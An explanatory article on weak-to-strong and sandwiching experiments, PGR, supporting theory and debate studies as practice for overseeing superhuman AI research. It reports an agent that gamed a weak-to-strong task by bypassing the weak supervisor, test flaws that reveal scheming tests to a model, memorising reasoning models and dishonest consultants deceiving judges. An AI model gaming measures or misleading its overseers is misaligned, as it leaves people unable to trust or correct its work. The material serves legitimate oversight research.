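# Weak-to-strong and sandwiching experiments as practice for supervising superhuman research

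## What are weak-to-strong and sandwiching experiments, and what are they practice for?

Weak-to-strong and sandwiching experiments are two ways to study how a less capable party can supervise a more capable AI system. In a sandwiching experiment, people without expert knowledge supervise a model that outperforms them at some task, and experts judge the outcome. In a weak-to-strong experiment, a small model acts as the supervisor by supplying the training labels for a larger one. Researchers use both as small-scale practice for a problem they expect to face later, when AI systems do work, including scientific research, that no person can reliably judge.

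### Where human feedback stops working

Developers steer today's language models largely by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare several of a model's answers to the same request and mark the one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict these preferences, and the developers then train the first model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) observe in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that RLHF is very effective when the people comparing answers can tell good behaviour from bad. But it reinforces whatever they approve of, even when they are wrong. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) notes that current training methods assume reliable human judges, but that human experts specialise more narrowly as tasks get harder, so a hard enough task may have no single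 competent judge.

For example, an AI agent might run experiments on a new language model and conclude that the model is not scheming, meaning that it is not strategically pursuing a hidden objective. A reader can confirm that the code runs and that the figures in the agent's report match the logs. It is much harder to establish whether the experiments could have detected scheming at all. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute imagine an agent that names its test file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model that it is being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to make this mistake, so a reviewer might not think to look for it. The report reads equally well with or without the flaw, and a reader who rates it highly also rewards the flaw.

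Bowkis and colleagues call judgements like this one hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, meaning tasks that lack clear criteria of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. The systematic flaws cause the difficulty, because errors in a constant direction don't cancel out over many ratings, as random errors tend to. The lack of clear criteria is not a problem by itself. People reliably recognise pictures of buses, for example, though hardly anyone could write down the criteria they use.

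People can also lose track of AI work because there is too much of it. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, think this volume could overwhelm human oversight long before AI output exceeds what experts can understand. They cite reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes at least 75% of the companies' new code, and an OpenAI researcher who admits to barely looking at raw code any more. The experiments described here deal mainly with the gap in ability, where the supervisor could not judge the work well even with time to read it.

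### Sandwiching

Studying that gap directly would require an AI system that outperforms people in every area, and the researchers would then have no way to score it. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed instead using a task at which a model already does better than some people and worse than others. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) turned her proposal into an experimental design with three parties.

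- The non-experts understand the task and make an honest effort at it, but lack some knowledge or skill that they would need to do it, or to judge the model's attempts, without help.
- The model has most of the knowledge the task requires but does not reliably apply it.
- The experts can do the task and can judge the model. They stay out of the experiment until the end.

Cotra's example was getting medical advice from a language model that has absorbed more medical research than any one clinician, along with a good deal of debunked research and uninformed chatter. The challenge is for a group of people with no medical training to get only sound advice from it. They may question the model, prompt it or train it further, but they may not consult a clinician or a medical textbook. They could ask the same question in many different ways and accept only answers that stay the same and come with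 consistent reasons, though this isn't guaranteed to work.

Bowman and colleagues describe the work as two loops. In the inner loop, the non-experts keep trying until they are convinced that the model performs well, and the experts then compare the result with what the model does under their own careful supervision. In the outer loop, the researchers revise the supervision method and run the inner loop again. They want a method that lets non-experts succeed on the first attempt without experts correcting them, because nobody will be able to do that for a superhuman system.

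The methods being tested, called scalable oversight, help people judge AI work that they could not judge reliably unaided. A model may criticise another model's answer, two models may debate in front of a human judge, or people may split a task into parts small enough to check. Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case in which a leading AI company uses such a protocol in production. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies the three roles to software, with users who cannot fully specify what they want or verify what they get, a model that drafts the program's requirements, and an expert evaluator. An answer key can also replace the experts. Bowman and colleagues used one in their own trial, where people working with an unreliable chat assistant scored higher than the assistant alone and higher than they did unaided.

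### Weak-to-strong

Burns and colleagues, then at OpenAI, replaced the human supervisor with a small model. OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), the announcement of their paper, explains that people supervise models weaker than themselves in ordinary machine learning, but will supervise models smarter than themselves in the future. Researchers cannot yet study that future case directly, but they can have a small model supervise a large one, so that the supervisor is still weaker than the model it supervises.

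The experiment needs a task with known correct answers, called the ground truth, and consists of three training runs. Each run starts with a pretrained model, which has already learned from a large body of text, and trains it further on the task.

1. The researchers train a small model on the ground truth. This is the weak supervisor. They then have it answer a fresh set of questions, and its answers, mistakes included, become the weak labels.
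2. They train a large model on the weak labels. This is the strong student.
3. They train the same large model, from the same starting point, on the ground truth instead. Its score is the ceiling, an estimate of the best that the large model can do on the task.

Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when the student outscores its supervisor. This is counterintuitive, as *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) notes, because training pushes the student to match the weak labels, including the wrong ones. Burns and colleagues still found it in nearly every setting they tried, though the extent varied widely.

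To express the degree they defined the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's score − supervisor's score) ÷ (ceiling − supervisor's score)

Suppose the supervisor answers 60% of the test questions correctly, the student 70%, and the large model trained on ground truth 80%. The student has gained 10 points out of a possible 20, so the PGR is 0.5. A student that copied its supervisor perfectly would also score 60%, for a PGR of 0, and one that scored 80% would have a PGR of 1. A student that scored below 60% would have a negative PGR.

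PGR is a ratio, so it doesn't measure how accurate the student is. Scores of 90%, 92% and 94% also give a PGR of 0.5, but that student gets 8 questions in a hundred wrong, compared with 30 in the first example. No one could calculate a PGR for work that people cannot evaluate, because both the ceiling and the scoring require the ground truth. Burns and colleagues acknowledge this, and use the correct answers for scientific purposes.

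None of the three runs has a human supervisor. People choose the task, write the code and read the scores, but nobody has to judge an answer that is beyond them. This helps the researchers, who can repeat the experiment quickly with any pair of models and without recruiting participants. But it weakens any claim that the experiments train people to supervise.

### What supervising superhuman research would demand

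Both designs are mostly about getting good answers to a set of questions. Supervising a body of research requires more. Bowkis and colleagues consider a programme in which AI agents do a growing share of alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend. The programme's end product is an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next AI system is not scheming. Their analysis yields five requirements for supervising such a programme.

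1. Choosing what to measure. Nobody can safely put an advanced system in a position to do serious harm and wait to see what happens. Researchers therefore measure substitutes, such as performance on honesty tests or the behaviour of weaker and safer models, and somebody has to decide how much these reveal about the system in question. Anthropic, in a report of August 2026, called measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging".
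2. Checking single results. This is the difficulty with the research report and its badly named file. Bowkis and colleagues expect it to grow, because training on human approval concentrates an agent's remaining errors among those that reviewers miss, and because some arguments may come to rest on concepts that people cannot follow.
3. Noticing when an agent games a measure. Here every figure in the report can be accurate while the score has come loose from the thing it stood for. In the experiment that Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes, an agent whose job was to improve weak-to-strong training on mathematics problems bypassed the weak supervisor and told the student to pick the most common answer.
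4. Weighing many related results together. Ten studies that share an assumption are worth less than ten that do not, and the supervisor has to work out by how much.
5. Deciding without an answer key. In most sciences a wrong conclusion eventually comes to light. Physicists believed in a light-bearing aether for much of the nineteenth century, until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's work of 1905 led them to give it up. With a safety assessment, the event that exposes the error may be the release of a dangerous system.

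A reviewer can check each paper carefully, find nothing wrong with its data or reasoning, and still misjudge how strongly the papers together support a conclusion. In an example from Bowkis and colleagues, ten papers each provide evidence that a new model is not scheming. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the chance of scheming is initially 50%, and that a paper always comes out favourable if the model is not scheming and half the time if it is. Ten independent favourable papers then lower the probability of scheming to about 0.1%. But suppose all ten rest on one assumption about how models work, which has a 10% chance of being false, and that if it is false, the papers come out favourable whether or not the model is scheming. The probability of scheming is then about 9%, some ninety times higher.

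### Method, evidence and practice

To call an experiment preparation for that kind of supervision can mean several things, and they do not stand or fall together.

An experiment can produce a method that may carry over to supervising superhuman research, such as a better way to train on flawed labels or a routine non-experts can use to cross-examine a model. Whether it does depends on how closely the future situation resembles the experiment in the ways that made the method work. Researchers call a difference between the two a disanalogy, and Burns and colleagues point out disanalogies in their own design that could make their results too optimistic.

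An experiment can also produce evidence about how hard the problem is, and here a failure may be more informative than a success. When Burns and colleagues trained the student to predict which chatbot answers people prefer, it usually recovered only about a tenth of the gap, which they took as a sign that plain RLHF will scale poorly. If an experiment is easier than the situation it imitates, a method that fails in the experiment will probably fail in the real situation too, but a success doesn't show that the method will work there.

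The experiments also give practice to the people who take part. Cotra argued for her proposal partly on this ground, and Bowman and colleagues likewise expect "experience with many (though not all) of its challenges". Only the people who took part gain this experience, whereas anyone can read about a method and apply it. In Bowman and colleagues' trial, the supervisors were ten participants hired through a data-labelling company, but researchers would presumably be the ones who one day have to sign a safety assessment. In a weak-to-strong experiment, the supervisor is a small model, so the researchers who run it get practice in designing tests and deciding whether to believe a score, but none in judging answers that are beyond them.

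A single project can even produce better methods without giving people much practice at developing them. In the Anthropic experiment, nine copies of the company's model Claude searched for better weak-to-strong training methods and reached a far higher PGR than two human researchers had. The agents did the inventing and tuning that would otherwise have given people practice, which left people to inspect the agents' work for cheating.

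## How can a model trained by a weaker model outperform it?

A pretrained language model has learned a good deal about most tasks before anyone trains it on them. For example, a large model whose pretraining data included millions of film reviews can probably already tell praise from complaint, and only has to learn that this is the task. Burns and colleagues therefore thought that a weak supervisor only has to elicit an ability the student already has, rather than teach it a new one, and that labels with a fair number of mistakes may be enough for that.

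Plain training rewards the student for copying the supervisor's mistakes as well as its correct answers, so the student can outperform the supervisor only if something stops it from copying some of those mistakes.

### Results on three kinds of task

Burns and colleagues used base models from the GPT-4 family, which had learned to predict text but had no training as assistants. The largest had used about ten million times as much computing power in pretraining as the smallest. The models worked on three kinds of task:

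- Language tasks, from 22 public datasets on subjects such as ethics, common sense and science. The researchers turned them all into yes-or-no questions, for example whether a proposed answer to a science question is correct, so guessing scores 50%.
- Chess puzzles, in which the model reads the moves of a game so far and has to name the best next move.
- Preference data from the training of ChatGPT. The model reads a conversation and two possible replies, and predicts which one a person preferred. This is the job of the reward model in RLHF.

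On the language tasks, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even when the supervisor was tiny, and the largest students often recovered more than half. PGR rose with the size of the student, which is encouraging because a larger student also means a wider gap between the two models.

On chess puzzles, by contrast, PGR for any given supervisor fell as the student grew. It could exceed 40% when the two models were close in size, but was close to zero with the smallest supervisors. Some large students trained on weak labels scored lower than the same model did without any training on puzzles. On the preference data, PGR was usually the tenth already mentioned and almost never more than 20%, even when the two models were of similar size.

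The worst results therefore came from the task closest to how companies actually train their assistants. Burns and colleagues list the difference between the language tasks and the preference data as an unanswered question. The language tasks may have gone better partly because the models' ability was easy to draw out. On many of the seven datasets the researchers checked, the largest models did about as well with five solved examples in the prompt as after full training on correct labels. Pretraining had probably included similar questions too.

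The basic effect also appears in models not made by OpenAI. The interpretability team at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, used a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters to supervise a Llama 3 model with 8 billion. They tested 25 language datasets, most of them from the original study. On four of these, all the models were almost perfect, which left no gap to recover. PGR was positive on the other 21.

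### Three remedies

Burns and colleagues tried to raise PGR in about a dozen ways, and three of them worked on at least one task.

The most successful was an auxiliary confidence loss. A loss is the quantity that training tries to make small, here the distance between the student's answer and a target. In plain training the target is the weak label. The confidence loss mixes the weak label with the student's own current answer, rounded to a definite yes or no:

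target = (1 − α) × weak label + α × student's rounded answer

Suppose the supervisor gives a 30% probability that an answer is correct, while the student gives 90%. Plain training would pull the student down towards 30%. With α at 0.75, the value for the largest students, the student's answer counts as 1 and the target becomes 0.25 × 0.30 + 0.75 × 1, or about 83%, so training only slightly penalizes the student for disagreeing with the supervisor. The researchers start α at zero and raise it over the first fifth of training, so the student initially learns from the weak labels alone.

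For the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. With smaller students it did slightly worse than plain training. The method also needs a cut-off for what counts as a yes. The researchers set it so that half of the student's answers in each batch counted as yes, because they had balanced their datasets that way. They note that this is practical only for tasks with a few possible answers, which excludes most requests to a chat assistant or a research agent.

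In EleutherAI's replication, the confidence loss beat plain training on 16 of 21 datasets, but the difference was not statistically significant. As the team points out, the original results also show little effect between models of roughly these sizes, so the replication is weak evidence about how well the loss works in general. The team also tried several other changes, including having the trained student relabel the data and training a fresh copy on the new labels, and none helped consistently.

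Bootstrapping replaces one large step with several small ones. The smallest model labels examples for a somewhat larger one, which then labels a new set for a larger one still, and so on up to the final student. On chess, using two intermediate models improved PGR, especially for the largest students, and accuracy kept rising with student size where it had flattened out without bootstrapping. Bootstrapping helped only slightly on the language tasks and not at all on the preference data, which makes sense because chess was the only task on which a wider gap between the models had clearly hurt results.

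For the preference data, the researchers used unsupervised finetuning, meaning extra training on relevant text without labels. They removed the record of which reply people preferred and trained the student to predict the text of the conversations, including both good and bad replies. They then trained it on the weak labels. PGR rose by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points, measured against a ceiling model that had received the same extra training. However, some of the replies may have come from people or stronger models, so the text may have carried knowledge that a real weak supervisor could not provide.

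Much of the later work tries to decide which weak labels to use. Burns and colleagues tried keeping only the labels the supervisor was most confident in, but this helped only when the labels were very poor, around 60% correct. Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, instead train the student to estimate the probability that it already knows the answer to a question. When the estimate is above 80%, the student trains on its own answer. Otherwise, it trains on the weak label, adjusted slightly towards the labels of similar questions.

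They tested the method on science questions (SciQ), yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ) and commonsense reading comprehension (CosmosQA). The student was a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, and the supervisor was either GPT-2 or a Qwen model with 1.8 billion. The table gives the PGR in per cent.

| Supervisor | Training method | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Plain | 46 | 4 | 21 |
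| GPT-2 | Confidence loss | 61 | −11 | 27 |
| GPT-2 | Selective | 65 | 15 | 35 |
| Qwen 1.8B | Plain | 45 | 18 | 21 |
| Qwen 1.8B | Confidence loss | 59 | 33 | 21 |
| Qwen 1.8B | Selective | 71 | 41 | 45 |

Selective training does best in every column. But with GPT-2 as the supervisor, the student still reached only 69% accuracy on BoolQ, against a ceiling of 90%. The student learned to estimate its own knowledge by training on other datasets with correct answers, so the method assumes that this ability carries over from questions people can check to questions they can't. The researchers found that it carried over from science questions to reading comprehension and mathematics, but people can check the answers in all of these areas.

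The confidence loss shows that choosing a method on one task and using it on another is risky. With GPT-2 supervising, it added 15 points on SciQ but turned a small gain on BoolQ into a loss. A likely reason is that the BoolQ labels had taught the student almost nothing, so the confidence loss reinforced answers little better than guesses. Somebody with only the weak labels would have had no scores to tell the two cases apart.

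### Overfitting to the supervisor

Overfitting usually means that a model memorises its training examples and does worse on new ones, typically after several passes through the data. In weak-to-strong training, it can begin during the first pass, before the student has seen any example twice. The student learns general patterns in the supervisor's answers, including systematic errors, and applies them to new questions.

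Burns and colleagues saw this most clearly when the gap between the models was large. The student's accuracy, measured against the correct answers, rose at first but began to fall well before the end of the first pass through the training data, even though the student was still fitting the weak model's labels. Stopping at the peak would have raised PGR by about 5 points on the preference data and about 15 on the language tasks.

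Stopping training at the peak isn't a usable method, because finding the peak requires the correct answers. Without them, a supervisor can measure only how closely the student matches the weak labels. Stopping when that match is closest doesn't require the correct answers, but on the language tasks it gave a PGR about 10 points lower than stopping at the true peak. This rule favors a student that agrees with the supervisor even where the supervisor is wrong. With the confidence loss, the advantage of stopping at the true peak shrank from 15 points to about 5 for large gaps between supervisor and student.

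Researchers also use correct answers to choose their methods. Burns and colleagues checked their students against the ground truth many times during development, which is how they learned that the confidence loss helped while stronger weight decay, dropout and added label noise did not. They kept the largest model and about half of the language datasets out of development. That protects the reported figures against lucky choices, but it doesn't help a future supervisor who has to choose a method with no answers at all. EleutherAI's researchers draw the same conclusion from their mixed results, and argue that somebody would still have to verify the student with a signal more reliable than ordinary human supervision.

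A student's internal activity may also contain correct answers that the student doesn't give. Burns and colleagues tested this with a linear probe, a simple classifier that they trained on correct answers to predict the right answer from a model's internal activity. Before the student was trained on weak labels, the probe averaged 72% accuracy over a subset of the language tasks. Afterward it averaged 78%, well above the accuracy of the student's own answers and not far below the 82% of a model trained fully on ground truth. So training on flawed labels had made the correct answers easier to find inside the model, even where the model repeated the supervisor's errors.

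*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) studies the rise and fall in networks simple enough for mathematical proof. The data resemble pictures of dogs that can be recognised by the face, which is easy to learn, or by the tail, which is harder. The weak network can only learn faces, so it guesses on pictures that show only a tail. But it correctly labels pictures that show both, and the stronger network can learn tails from these. If enough of the data shows both, the stronger network can then get the tail-only pictures right. By the same logic, a stronger model could not learn to recognise a kind of error in AI research from its supervisor's labels if that error never appeared together with a sign the supervisor could recognise.

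They proved that, with plenty of data, the strong network can reach almost zero error on new pictures while still disagreeing with a noticeable share of its training labels. In their experiments, when they kept training until it matched every label, its error went back to about that of the weak network. With less data, the strong network fits all the labels anyway, and whether this does harm depends on the amount of data.

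### What the theory guarantees

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that under certain conditions the student must improve on its supervisor by at least as much as it disagrees with it. Their main result is about regression, in which a model predicts a number. A model's error is the average squared difference between its predictions and the true values. The misfit is the average squared difference between the student's predictions, after training, and the supervisor's labels. The result is then:

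student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

If the supervisor's error is 0.30 and the misfit is 0.12, the student's error is at most 0.18. (These are squared distances, so 0.30 doesn't mean that 30% of the answers are wrong.) A student able to copy all of the supervisor's errors would have a misfit of zero. Its predictions would be identical to the supervisor's, so its error would be exactly 0.30, equal to the bound.

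The proof treats every function that a model might compute as a point in space, where the squared distance between two points measures how much their predictions differ. The functions that the student can learn form a region. The true function lies inside this region, and the supervisor usually lies outside it. Training moves the student to the point in the region nearest to the supervisor. If the region has no dents, the lines from that point to the supervisor and to the true function meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance from the supervisor to the true function is then at least the sum of the squared distances from the trained student to each of them.

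This requires three assumptions.

1. The region is convex, meaning that the average of any two functions the student can learn is also one it can learn. This holds when training adjusts only the last layer of a network. In their main experiments Burns and colleagues trained the whole network, for which it need not hold.
2. One of the functions that the student can learn is exactly the truth.
3. Training finds the best possible fit to the supervisor over all possible data, and not just over a sample.

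Charikar and colleagues also proved a version without the last two assumptions. It adds error terms to the bound, which shrink as the student's best function gets closer to the truth and as the sample grows. In their experiments on artificial and real data, the gain closely matched the misfit. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) extends the result to classification, with a different measure of distance.

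A simple example shows which of the supervisor's errors the student removes. Suppose the student can only learn straight lines and the truth is a straight line. The supervisor's labels wobble around that line and also tilt it. The best straight line through the labels can't follow the wobble, but it reproduces the tilt. If the wobble contributes 0.12 to the supervisor's error and the tilt 0.18, the student's error will be 0.18. If the labels were only tilted, the student would inherit all of the supervisor's error, however strong the student was. The systematic flaws in human judgement that make some research hard to supervise could well be like the tilt.

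A supervisor can measure the misfit without knowing the correct answers, because it compares the student only with the weak labels. But the misfit proves that the student has improved on its supervisor only if the student is capable of learning the correct answers, at least approximately, and nobody could check that for superhuman work. A student may also disagree with its supervisor because it is bad at the task, and its misfit would look the same.

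Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, give a different account for classification, in which the student corrects its teacher when it can't reproduce the teacher's mistakes without making further mistakes elsewhere. In their example, the teacher is a crude rule that labels reviews containing "incredible" as positive and reviews containing "horrible" as negative, and leaves all others unlabelled. The rule wrongly labels "an incredible waste of two hours" as positive, but correctly labels "a horrible waste of two hours" as negative. A student that treats texts of similar meaning alike can't easily fit both labels. If most of the similar texts have correct labels, the student fits its training data better by classifying the first text as negative, despite its positive label.

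Their theorems turn this into two conditions. The wrongly labelled cases must have enough correctly labelled neighbours, and the student must usually give neighbouring cases the same answer. The second condition depends heavily on the student's design. A student that only counts words can put all its weight on "incredible" and "horrible", fit every label and learn nothing beyond the rule. The researchers also trained a simple classifier on top of a pretrained model of sentence meaning. This student improved on the rule where the rule applied and did reasonably well on the unlabelled reviews too.

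The first condition can fail even with an excellent student. If the supervisor mislabels every sarcastic review, most of a sarcastic review's neighbours are mislabelled too, and the student has no basis for correcting the error. Whether the student can outperform the supervisor therefore depends heavily on whether the supervisor's mistakes are scattered among correct answers or clustered together. The theory also assumes that the supervisor is right more than half the time within each class.

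### Unfamiliar and difficult material

In most of these experiments, the supervisor labels the same kind of questions it was trained on. A person supervising frontier research would often have to judge unfamiliar material. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) compare this to a radiologist reading scans from an unfamiliar machine. They trained a weak image classifier on ordinary photographs and had it label 19 types of corrupted photographs. For 11 of the 19 types, the student did worse than its supervisor.

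Their remedy, RAVEN, uses several weak models as supervisors. The student first trains only on images that they all label the same way. It then trains on all the images, using a weighted mixture of the supervisors' labels, and the training adjusts the weights along with the student. In most cases the best supervisor ended up with the largest weight, although no correct answers were available to identify it. Jeon and colleagues report results more than 30% better than competing methods on unfamiliar data. RAVEN relies on some supervisors performing better than others, and would presumably do little about a mistake that they all share.

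A model trained only on easy examples can do poorly on hard ones, even when every label is correct. Burns and colleagues trained models on easy chess puzzles with the right answers, as if people had labelled the puzzles they could solve and left out the rest. The models improved on average, but on the hardest puzzles they did no better than models with no puzzle training, and sometimes slightly worse. On the language tasks, however, large models trained on easy questions often did well on the whole test set.

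In *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025) analyze a mathematical model in which two training methods each leave the student with an error that no amount of additional data removes. One method is plain training on the weak model's answers. The other is label refinement, in which the strong model sees several of the weak model's answers as examples, writes its own answers to new questions, and trains on those. In the mathematical model, the student can respond in several ways and has to work out from the weak answers which one the task calls for. Because those answers are flawed, refinement leaves some weight on the wrong ways of responding.

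This is compatible with the misfit result, which guarantees only that the student beats its supervisor, not that it reaches the truth. In the example above, the error would stay at 0.18 however many more labels were added. Somerstep and colleagues construct a procedure that does converge on the truth, so the flawed labels contain enough information in principle. They describe the procedure as idealised and possibly impractical for real tasks such as mathematical reasoning.

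### From labels to reasoning and action

Weak supervision has done worse with worked solutions than with yes-or-no labels, which leave the student free to reach the answer in its own way. When Somerstep and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on weak models' answers to GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, it learned no mathematical reasoning from them. Refined answers also fell short of answers from a capable model. A plausible explanation is that the student learns to reproduce the weak model's steps, including the errors in them.

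Developers now train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model writes out its reasoning and receives a reward if the final answer is right. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) tests what happens when that supervision is weak, using Qwen and Llama models on mathematics, science and graph problems. Success depended on how quickly the model reached its maximum reward in training. Models that reached it quickly had often memorised the answers and wrote reasoning that did not justify them, while those that improved for longer carried their ability over to new problems. Models needed earlier training on explicit reasoning to do this, and training on the same problems without the reasoning did not work.

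A reviewer who looked only at final answers would have rated the memorising models highly. One response is to judge each step of the reasoning instead, using a process reward model. *DC-W2S* (2026) trains such a model for biological reasoning on weak labels, selecting the more reliable ones from a noisy set. Judging such reasoning is closer to supervising research than sorting reviews is, but somebody still has to establish which labels are reliable.

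*Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to agents, which complete a task through a series of actions. A weak agent attempts each task many times, and the researchers merge its attempts into a tree that branches wherever two attempts diverge. Where one branch led to success and another to failure, the strong agent learns to prefer the action that began the successful one. In some tests, the strong agent outperformed a copy of itself trained on expert demonstrations. However, the task environment provides the scores that separate success from failure, so the weak agent never has to judge its own attempts.

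## How well do non-experts supervise a model that knows more than they do?

Sandwiching puts people back in the supervisor's role. Bowman and colleagues tested the simplest form of supervision, an ordinary chat with an assistant. It made participants much more accurate, but they still fell well short of experts and were often certain of wrong answers.

### People working with a chat assistant

The trial used two sets of four-option multiple-choice questions. MMLU contains exam questions at high-school, university and professional level, many of which require specialist knowledge. QuALITY tests reading comprehension on stories of about 5,000 words, which take 15 to 30 minutes to read. Participants had five minutes per question, so they could not read the story in full.

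For each task, five people answered 100 questions with help from the assistant, a 52-billion-parameter language model, and then another 100 without it. They could ask the assistant anything and reset the conversation to start again. Because the assisted questions came first, any skill they gained along the way would have made the assistant look less useful. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

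| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57 | 49 |
| Assistant alone, plain prompt | 57 | 59 |
| Assistant alone, best prompting | 66 | 67 |
| People with the assistant | 75 | 77 |
| People with the assistant, votes combined | 78 | 86 |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90 | 94 |

In the best prompting method, the assistant wrote out its reasoning 20 times, and a second model picked the most promising attempt. People with the assistant beat this method by about 10 points on both tasks, closing roughly two fifths of the remaining gap to the experts. *Confirmation bias*, a 2025 paper on scalable oversight, compares this gain with other research on human-AI teams, in which the benefit depended heavily on the task.

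The participants' notes show how they achieved the gain. They learned to trust the assistant on facts but to distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. On MMLU, they turned each option into a separate true-or-false question, reset the conversation between questions, and looked for contradictions among the answers. On QuALITY, they asked for quotations and then searched the story for them. So the assistant supplied most of the knowledge, while the people did a good deal of the reasoning. Supervisors of a system that also reasons better than they do would have less to contribute.

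Access to the assistant also made people more confident. On MMLU, their confidence rose from 54% to 80%, while their accuracy rose only from 57% to 75%. The participants' combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99% on 84 of the 100 MMLU questions, but only 81% of those answers were correct. Somebody without an answer key would have had no reason to doubt the wrong ones. Bowman and colleagues consider the method too weak for high-stakes use, because the participants sometimes accepted plausible false claims that they could not check.

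### What the trial left out

Cotra's proposal allows the non-experts to train the model, but Bowman and colleagues only let the participants talk to it. They argue that a success under this restriction is nearly as informative, since the answers could later serve as training data. But about a quarter of the answers were wrong. A model trained on them might avoid some of the errors, as strong students do in weak-to-strong experiments. It might also learn to give whatever answers the participants find convincing, correct or not. The trial provides no evidence either way, because no model was trained on the participants' judgements.

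The researchers also told participants the correct answer after every question to encourage them to try different ways of questioning the assistant. Accuracy rose by only 0.7 points on average between the first and second halves of the assisted questions. Still, the feedback removed one of the hardest parts of the problem, which is deciding without an answer key when a method is reliable enough to use.

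The results exclude one participant from each group of five. Without help, one scored 84% on MMLU and the other 89% on QuALITY, well above the assistant's best results. There was good reason to exclude them, since the design doesn't fit people who outperform the model. But Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that this also makes it harder to see cases in which the assistant doesn't help at all.

### Choosing a task

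A good sandwiching project needs a final measure the researchers can trust, such as the judgment of experts or of people who have seen material the participants have not. The model must also be capable of outperforming the participants, which researchers can check, for example, by training it on the trusted measure and seeing how well it does.

Simple methods, such as training the model on the participants' ratings, must also leave it well short of what it could achieve, mainly because they fail to draw out its ability. If larger models do no better under the same methods, a lack of ability is probably not the cause. Finally, the researchers need a plausible method to try.

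The MMLU half of Bowman and colleagues' trial barely meets the requirement that the model outperform the participants. With a plain prompt, the assistant scored the same as the average participant, and it scored higher only with more elaborate prompting. It also fell short partly because it reasoned poorly, and no method of supervision could have elicited an ability it lacked. The need for a trustworthy measure also favours questions with one correct answer, which excludes most research tasks.

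These studies are also slow. Recruiting participants and setting up the experiment usually takes several weeks, and a person can spend tens of minutes on a single question. Researchers may have to revise the method many times before it works, and then they need enough answers to measure average accuracy. The time people must spend would also limit the use of such methods on real research. Bodkin and colleagues know of no work on extending human oversight to the volume of code and experiments that automated AI research produces.

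Bowman has therefore proposed artificial sandwiching, in which a second language model takes the non-expert's place. Researchers choose a weaker model, or handicap a capable one so that it can't do the task alone. For example, a model that can read only short texts might question one that has read a long document. A trial that would take weeks with people takes a few hours, so researchers can discard bad ideas before they recruit anyone.

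When a weaker model replaces the human supervisor, researchers get no practice in working with human supervisors or in dealing with the ways a model's behaviour departs from what people want. The substitution can also remove the need for supervision. If the two models differ only in ability, the weaker one does best by asking the stronger one for the answer and accepting it. Supervision is needed only if the researchers give the stronger model a reason to mislead, for instance by telling it to argue for a wrong answer.

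### Debates about a story the judge has not read

In debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two equally capable models argue for opposite answers before a less capable judge. If it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, models trained to win debates should learn to tell the truth. Most experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which a single consultant argues for one answer and the judge questions the consultant. Researchers assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time. This imitates a bad case of RLHF, in which the people giving feedback cannot tell true answers from false ones.

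The first tests with human judges found no benefit from debate. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave 194 online workers 90 seconds with a QuALITY story to choose between two answers. On the largest group of questions, the workers were right 68% of the time with the story alone, 73% when they also saw quotations that hired writers had picked to support each answer, and 72% when they saw the writers' arguments as well.

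Those arguments included no rebuttals, so the team added them in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022). They kept the best 16 of 32 judges and allowed five minutes per judgement. With a mild incentive to abstain when unsure, judges who read the arguments and rebuttals chose the right answer 72% of the time, compared with 75% for judges who had only the story and quotations. The difference was not statistically significant.

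Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, hid the story from the judges, who saw only the debaters' arguments and short quotations. People played the debaters, as stand-ins for future AI systems. The 19 participants, 12 of them members of New York University's debate team, completed 413 sessions between February and August 2023. The judges began each session close to a 50/50 guess and reached 84% accuracy after debates and 74% after consultancies.

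Dishonest consultants deceived the judges 40% of the time. In about half of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge failed to get the decisive evidence from a dishonest consultant. In a debate, the opponent has a strong incentive to present that evidence. Judges' mistakes in debates more often involved an honest debater who overlooked useful evidence or a judge who ended the debate too early.

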